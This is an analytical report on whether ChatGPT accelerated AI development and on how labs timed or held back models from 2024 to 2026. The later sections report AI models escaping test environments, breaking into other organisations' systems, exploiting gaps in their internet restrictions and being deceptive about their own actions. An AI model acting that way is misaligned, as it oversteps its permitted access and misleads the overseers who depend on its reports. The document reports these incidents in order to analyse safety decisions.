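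The two sets of models differ, so the gap between 4.4 and 5 is poor evidence of a speed-up. The fivefold rate also began more than two years before ChatGPT. A modest change in late 2022, such as from 4.5 times a year to 5.5, could still fall within the range of uncertainty. The most recent years are also harder to measure. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Either growth paused or developers did not disclose enough about larger runs for anyone to estimate them.

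Compute has grown steadily, but ChatGPT may have kept that growth from slowing, because sustaining it has become very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5 times a year, so a lab that spent $10 million on a training run in late 2022 would need about $1.5 billion to keep pace four years later. Google and Microsoft could have afforded that without a hit chatbot, but they would have had less reason to spend the money, and a start-up would have struggled to raise it.

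The supply of AI chips changed more visibly. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of the 2023 surge came from Nvidia's better H100 chip, which the company had announced in March 2022. Epoch AI's dashboard gives no comparable rate for 2022, so it is unclear how much faster than usual supply grew in 2023.

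### Scores across many tests

A single test is a bad guide to long-term progress because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests on one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. The record rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The highest score in the September 2026 data was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

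The lower rate doesn't measure progress before ChatGPT, because the line starts with GPT-4, which came out more than three months after ChatGPT. It does show that the best public score barely moved in the first year of the race. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first model to pass it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024. Rivals were catching up to GPT-4 during that year. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 114.7 in May 2023, and Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July.

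GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in June 2023, a gain equal to more than two years of progress at the rate that followed. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, so the gain can't have been a response to ChatGPT's success. But because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, comparing the models available in October 2022 with those available in April 2023 shows a dramatic improvement just after ChatGPT.

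In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration it put at 90%. That change came about 17 months after ChatGPT's launch. However, the data contain less than a year of models from before ChatGPT, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the analysis could easily have missed a smaller change in late 2022.

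In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the acceleration more thoroughly on four measures. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well.

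The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The method was also designed to detect recent changes. For the index, the first set of early data ran to June 2024, so the researchers scored the curves only on how well they predicted models released after that.

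### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve puts its success rate at 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

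*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that AI models' time horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and for those since 2024, every 89 days. These figures suggest a faster pace after ChatGPT, but the periods overlap, so the long-run average includes the recent years. The only models from before ChatGPT are three from OpenAI (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), which METR did not retest when it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The post-2023 doubling time was 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 on the new one, though METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models.

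The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also makes ChatGPT a less likely cause, because OpenAI had trained both models before it launched ChatGPT. Epoch AI dates its result for GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4's release. The increase from 30 seconds to 4 minutes is three doublings, or one about every four months, which is as fast as METR's average since 2023. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the faster pace may have started before the public race.

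By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The newest models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a range of 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model that had inflated recent horizons by much more than earlier ones, which can make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't.

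AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This finding covers only a few months, all long after ChatGPT's launch, so it is better evidence of the size of recent progress than of when the pace changed.

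### Time between major releases

Release dates are hard to interpret because companies give many small updates a new name. Under a strict rule, only a new generation of a company's main line of language models counts as a major release. At OpenAI and Anthropic that means a new whole number after GPT or Claude, and at Google it means LaMDA, PaLM, PaLM 2 and each whole-numbered Gemini. The interval between major releases runs from one public announcement to the next, whether or not outsiders could use the model. A looser rule counts every release that raised the developer's own best score on the Epoch index, using data from 2023 to August 2026.

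| Developer | Strict rule: months between generations | Looser rule: median days between releases, 2023–2024 | Looser rule: median days, 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 to GPT-4: 34; to GPT-5: 29 | 85 | 57 |
| Google | LaMDA to PaLM: 11; to PaLM 2: 13; to Gemini: 7; to Gemini 2: 12; to Gemini 3: 11 | 143 | 81 |
| Anthropic | Claude to Claude 2: 4; to Claude 3: 8; to Claude 4: 15; to Claude 5: 13 | 118 | 70 |

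Under the strict rule, the time between model generations shows no clear change after ChatGPT. Google took 11 months from LaMDA to PaLM before the launch, and 11 months from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 long after it. The gaps between Anthropic's generations have grown since 2023. OpenAI's gap shortened slightly. It would have shortened much more if the rule counted o1, its first reasoning model, as a new generation, because the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would split into gaps of 18 and 11 months.

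Under the looser rule, all three developers were releasing better models more often by 2025 and 2026, with waits between them a third to almost a half shorter than in 2023 and 2024. There is no equivalent figure for the years before ChatGPT. Some of the change comes from companies selling intermediate versions that they might once have held back until the next generation. Frequent small releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI also ran its capability analysis on daily values that filled in the gaps between releases, and still found an acceleration.

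Rivals have also become quicker to match one another. No other developer equalled GPT-4's score on the index for 352 days. Google passed the full version of o1 after 104 days and GPT-5 after 103. The Decoder reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median stay there was about seven weeks. More intense competition could explain this pattern, but so could published research, departing employees and a growing number of well-funded labs. A lead of one or two points is also smaller than the uncertainty in most of the scores.

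### Capital spending

Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest networks of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their capital expenditure is their spending on long-lived assets, including buildings, servers and chips. The figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column shows what they would have spent if their spending had kept growing at 28% a year, its average rate between 2020 and 2022.

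| Year | Spending | Change from previous year | At 28% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | $204 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | $261 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | $334 billion |
| 2026, partly forecast | $777 billion | +87% | $427 billion |

Spending fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's launch and did not exceed the earlier trend until 2025, but it has since risen far above it. That trend is only a rough guide because it is based on three years that included the pandemic. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) expects five of these companies to spend a further $5.3 trillion by 2030, after $1.1 trillion in the past five years. It also found that investment relative to the depreciation of existing assets has exceeded its dot-com peak.

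Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* measured the increase in capital expenditure from the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies define capital expenditure differently when they talk to investors, so Epoch AI added up cash spending and new finance leases, long-term rentals that work much like purchases. It found that this total had grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release and projected that it would reach $770 billion in 2026. Companies and analysts expected somewhat less at the time, but Vanguard's figure for 2026 is close to the projection.

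The 2023 dip in capital expenditure is compatible with that year's surge in chips if cloud companies cut other spending to buy AI chips, if more of the chips went to other buyers, or if each dollar bought more computing power. Such shifts aren't visible in total capital expenditure. Even in 2026, about a quarter of the spending was not for AI, according to an estimate by the research firm CreditSights reported in Silicon Canals.

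John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that spending had grown particularly fast since ChatGPT's launch. He was describing the timing and did not test whether ChatGPT caused the growth. Sundar Pichai's explanation of Alphabet's spending is more directly relevant to the race. In a remark quoted by Silicon Canals, he said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. An executive who reasons this way will spend more when competitors do, even before customers have shown they need the capacity. But Pichai did not mention ChatGPT in the remark, and by then Google faced several strong rivals.

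### From money to models

Investment can take years to produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use, takes about two years to build. One approved in January 2023 would open in early 2025. Training a model there could then take up to nine months, the longest run Epoch AI considers worthwhile. After further training and testing, the model might reach the public in late 2025 or early 2026.

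Developers can move faster by putting new chips in existing buildings or taking over computing power that others were using. Money raised in early 2023 and spent this way could have affected models released in 2024. Training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which gives a lab more total compute from the same chips. But nearly all the best models of 2023 must have depended largely on chips, staff and research that companies had paid for before they could react to ChatGPT.

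The delay makes it hard to link spending to results. The first effects of ChatGPT's success might have appeared around 2024, so the timing of an acceleration that year doesn't rule ChatGPT out as a cause. But the acceleration also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Much of the money also never reached the leading labs. Epoch AI notes that they use only part of the world's AI computing power, so total spending is a loose measure of what goes into their next models. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

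### Separating ChatGPT from other causes

Reasoning models are the main rival explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a computer can check, and let them use more computing power when answering. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes because they all arrived within a few months of each other. OpenAI may have developed the technique sooner because ChatGPT brought it money and users. But the technique might have worked just as well in a lab without a popular chatbot, and the scores can't show when such a lab would have tried it.

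By 2026, AI was also speeding up its own development. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined internal test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

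Lorica reports speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

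Programming provides some separate evidence. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher achieved. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

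Progress looks less dramatic in public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at those models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models undermine that reading. Unreleased models also complicate the comparison with 2022, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had better models than the public could use.

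AI's help with research makes ChatGPT's effect on the speed of progress even harder to isolate. Any speedup from coding agents is at most an indirect effect of ChatGPT, since companies could build those agents partly because investors had paid for larger models after its success. In data from longer after November 2022, there are more of these indirect effects and more other events that could have produced the same result.

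Of the four ways to speed up a rival, extra spending has the strongest support in these numbers. Competition is a stated motive for it, and spending has risen too much since 2024 to be continuing the earlier trend, although it is unknown how much of the increase is due to ChatGPT. Faster growth in capability has weaker support. Scores on programming and mathematics tests did begin to rise faster, but only when reasoning models arrived, and there are too few scores from before ChatGPT for a good comparison.

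The intervals between releases aren't a reliable way to detect earlier launches. A company can release one model six months early and delay the next by as much, which leaves its average interval unchanged.

None of these series measures safety testing. A developer that releases models twice as often may be testing each one for half as long, or it may have automated the testing. Outsiders know how long OpenAI held GPT-4 back only because the company disclosed when it finished training the model. A fair comparison would require such dates for many models from before and after ChatGPT, including unreleased ones. Some of that information exists inside the companies. The Indian Express notes that the models METR identified at Anthropic included an unreleased one from 2022.

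## Release timing and held-back models from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than GPT-4. Over the next two and a half years OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept overtaking one another, and a strong launch by one could win business from the others within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also held models back several times. Anthropic had kept quiet about holding back in 2022, but during this period both companies usually announced a hold while it was still in place, so it is easier to see what their rivals did in the meantime.

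### Claude 3 and the frontier

Perrigo reported that Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable AI system available to the public when it came out. Some people in AI safety felt misled because they had believed Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

They had reasons to believe it. Amodei had said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". The investor Dustin Moskovitz had the impression of a spoken commitment. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who talked with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a policy of training frontier models for research, releasing only the second-best ones and waiting for someone else to raise the public standard first.

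Anthropic had never published such a promise. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that after others set off the acceleration, Anthropic had done a lot "to stay on the frontier", which is compatible with matching competitors and arguably with leading them. One person who later joined the company said its strategy had always sounded looser than a promise to stay behind. As they described it, Anthropic would think carefully about each release and improve capabilities for the sake of safety research. By 2024 the press had also published parts of Anthropic's ambitious pitch to investors. A careful reader could have worked out that Anthropic meant to compete at the frontier. But the private conversations seem to have left a stronger impression than the public statements, and that impression may have helped Anthropic recruit engineers who didn't want to join a race.

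Claude 3 moved the frontier only slightly, barely passing the year-old GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's defenders said the model clearly surpassed GPT-4 only on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and did worse than an updated GPT-4 from November 2023. If they were right, Anthropic's advertising had claimed too much, but the release had done little to improve on the best publicly available models. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4o, ten weeks later, and there is no sign that Claude 3 affected the date.

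### Waiting for safeguards

In March 2023, Anthropic justified selling Claude on the grounds that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use was small. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published that September, instead made release depend on whether its safeguards were strong enough for the model. This rule allows a company to release a safe model far ahead of its rivals', even though the release can make them hurry just as much as a dangerous model would.

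Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. At level 2, a model may give instructions for making a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search would. At level 3, a model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. Anthropic must then protect the model better and block dangerous answers. If it can't do this immediately, it has to weaken the model or postpone the release.

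Bloomberg described an early test of the policy, which Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) retells. In February 2025 Anthropic was about to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use it to create biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. The tests lasted almost a week and showed that the model was less powerful than feared, so Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful", and no competitor seems to have slowed down in the meantime.

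Three months later Claude Opus 4 became the first model to which Anthropic applied level 3. In 2023 the company had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, including "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Opus 4 without having done all of this. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for level 4. It did, but the detailed tests were missing. Opus 4 still had the level 3 safeguards, so the broken promise concerned preparation for later models. The episode showed that Anthropic was willing to rewrite a voluntary rule when its models approached the point where it applied.

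### OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff, according to Goldman's summary of a report by The Information. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and added it to its search engine the same day. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users that October. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, but it was losing a lot of money and counting on raising another $100 billion.

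OpenAI postponed its advertising plans and other projects to put more resources into improving ChatGPT. Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week and wrote that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

This code red is better documented than Google's in 2022 because Altman declared it himself in writing, although outsiders know the memo only through the press. It clearly moved resources, but it can't have done much to create a model due a week later, since training and testing a model takes months. At most it brought the launch forward by days or weeks, and nobody can say by how much without OpenAI's earlier schedule. According to press reports, the work it displaced was mainly commercial, and there is no mention in them of cuts to safety testing.

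Launch dates alone are weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes released models on the same day, as on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. But by then OpenAI was releasing a better model about every 57 days, so roughly one Anthropic launch in four would have fallen within a week of an OpenAI launch even if the companies had chosen their dates independently. A company that deliberately launches on the same day as a rival may also only be moving a finished product by a few hours or days to get some of the attention.

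### "A significant lead"

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that its commitment to delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk depends on its lead over rivals. The new text, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

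Under the original policy, whether Anthropic had to wait depended on how dangerous the model was and how good the safeguards were. The revision made it depend on Anthropic's lead over competitors too. Anthropic waits if it is well ahead and its safeguards aren't ready, but the revised provision no longer requires it to wait if a rival has caught up. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and the provision doesn't set a number of months.

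Anthropic's argument extended its earlier case for staying near the frontier. On this view, a careful developer who stops alone lets the least careful of its rivals set the pace, while a leader can use some of its lead for safety and keep its position. That same week, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. OpenAI stepped in hours later, announcing a deal to supply models for classified networks. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use.

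The argument's weakness is that the promise lapses when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If all the leading labs adopted the same clause and were roughly level, none of them would have to wait. This could plausibly happen, given how often the leading lab has changed. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case only because it had talked most about safety. He thought the companies could have prevented the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

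### Claude Mythos

By its own account, Anthropic had a significant lead in the month it revised the policy. Amodei wrote in an October 2026 post on X that the company first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on how organisations adopt AI, says Anthropic had decided that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a broad release. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful people had a comparable model. General release followed in June, when Anthropic had stronger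 safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

General release came about four months after the first models. Not all of that wait was extra caution, since any company needs some time between finishing a model and selling it. OpenAI, for example, spent about seven months testing GPT-4. Mythos was a working product by early April at the latest, because partners were already using it. The restriction therefore kept it from other customers for at least about two months.

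Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't check his estimate, which he made while answering a critic. Rivals did keep making progress. By August OpenAI had a model whose hacking skills caused the company similar concern, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. It isn't clear whether Mythos led OpenAI or GLM's developer to move faster. Both could read in the system card what was possible two months before they could buy the model, which could have encouraged them. In 2022, by contrast, competitors had only rumours about Claude.

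A restricted release also limits only what customers can do. Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos-class models to build the next ones, and METR found that progress inside the company was already speeding up. Holding a model back can therefore leave the pace of development unchanged, or even widen the gap between what the lab has and what the public knows about.

### OpenAI's pause before GPT-6 Astra

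In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August it announced that it was pausing some internal work on another unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, at which a model could find unknown security flaws and write the programs to exploit them without human help. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI needed "a little longer" to release it safely. He added that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", which sounds like a criticism of how Anthropic had handled Mythos.

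Eleven days later OpenAI went further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking skills as the reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and security. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for two weeks, and its largest training run was still on hold while it tried out the new controls on smaller ones. Unlike Anthropic's handling of Mythos, this pause affected development as well as release.

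Anthropic did not join in. On 14 August it had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic may have been right, if its safeguards were better. But its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, because someone had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

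OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Some cybersecurity customers got it that day and other paying customers got it later, but people on the free and cheapest plans did not, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Two days before the launch, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would let only a limited group of testers use the model's strongest hacking tools, despite Altman's remark about a chosen few.

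The pause happened, but its effect on the launch is hard to measure because OpenAI had not published a release date. A two-week halt to one kind of training doesn't necessarily delay a finished model by two weeks. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort and that more of its researchers would have left otherwise. If he was right, competition for staff pushed OpenAI towards caution, against the pressure of competing for customers.

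### A call to slow down, and the next launch

Nine days after Astra's release, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the models in the Hugging Face incident had worked as a group, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

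His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

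Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps, and having an evaluator does not in itself slow a company down. Slowing down depended on the other two steps, which required rivals and governments to take part. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic could therefore keep releasing models without breaking its commitment, though a reader of the headline might have expected otherwise.

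Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. This is slightly at odds with his view that holding back Claude in 2022 was worthwhile because it gained the world a few months. Those months could still have had some value, for instance by giving governments more time, but by his later reasoning they were much less useful to safety research than the same number of months in 2026.

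According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman quickly agreed with Amodei on the first step and said OpenAI would adopt evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything.

A week after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum from Astra. The story, which The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), cited three unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Users of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's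 for the first time in over two and a half years. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and some potential investors had begun to question its lead with business customers.

Those figures cover a single month. Anthropic was still the larger business at the end of July, with annualised revenue above $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. One of the sources said Anthropic was evaluating the next model's safety as part of the decision. The report is therefore consistent with an ordinary launch that managers hoped would also help Anthropic compete with a rival.

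Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three days after the Reuters story and ten days after the essay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Reuters had not named the model under discussion, so it is unclear whether it was Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was not part of Anthropic's top range, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Because Opus 5.5 came out so soon after the story, it must have been nearly finished when the sources spoke, and Anthropic may have set the date before Astra appeared. If the sources were right, Astra influenced when Anthropic launched, and perhaps whether it launched at all that month. However, no earlier planned date is known, so the change can't be measured.

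### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within users' limits and telling them what it had done. She said that a model that gives up less easily when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to get round it in an unauthorised way. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting but worse at respecting limits.

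OpenAI had aimed to launch the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). In tests, the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor. This is the clearest of OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays because the press learned both the target date and the specific fault that had worsened. News outlets disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. Jain said the company would concentrate on making later models safer, which suggests it was cancelled. No customers had access in the meantime.

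The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An AI agent working on a training task had found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and used it to question a public chatbot.

Both decisions came within three weeks of Amodei's essay, which Altman had endorsed, but they are weak evidence that its call succeeded. OpenAI had already paused in August, before the essay, and this time it had new problems of its own that would have justified stopping anyway. Its restraint also did not slow Anthropic, which had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier and updated its two best models six weeks later.

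### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He acknowledged a tension in the company's strategy: setting an example works better when the company is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

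The stated purpose of the delay was to raise standards, and Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety, security and related work. Dozens of others had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Google had moved staff in roughly the opposite direction in December 2022. Anthropic was also building more secure computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

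Some reports confused this with another delay mentioned in the same essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six weeks as a postponed release. But in the passage Johnson quoted, Amodei said separately that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. He did not say how long that pause would last. He also said the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the two delays and noted that Anthropic had continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months.

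Postponing the training run does not affect any product now on sale. Months of further training and testing will follow the run, so any effect on the market will appear later in 2027. Amodei argued that a six-week delay is still substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. His argument is plausible if pre-training determines when the next model is finished. If a shortage of chips or staff would have held up the run anyway, the postponement delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks.

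Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the original date. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the November schedule or would see the day training began. It also noted that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to the pre-training of a new frontier model. This makes the delay more believable, since a company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, but it also means that the November announcement partly repeated public information. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could check the dates, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the labs were not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

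Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence of how much the delay cost the company, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock at that day's close.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The rule addresses a problem left open with Mythos, that a developer can use a model to speed up its own work while customers wait for access. Two weeks is short, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

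No rival was known to have matched the November delay by 5 December. There is also no documented case since 2024 of a company holding back a model because a competitor was doing so.

| What rivals did | Decision | Wait, and access in the meantime | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | No known case | | |
| Launched sooner | No established case | | |
| Carried on | Anthropic tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet further, February 2025 | Almost a week; not yet released | Competitors were hurrying out their own models |
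| Carried on | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | About four months; cyber-defence partners | OpenAI and a Chinese developer built models with strong hacking skills |
| Carried on | OpenAI pauses work on Astra, August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, 27 days from announcement to release; not yet released | Anthropic said it needed no pause |
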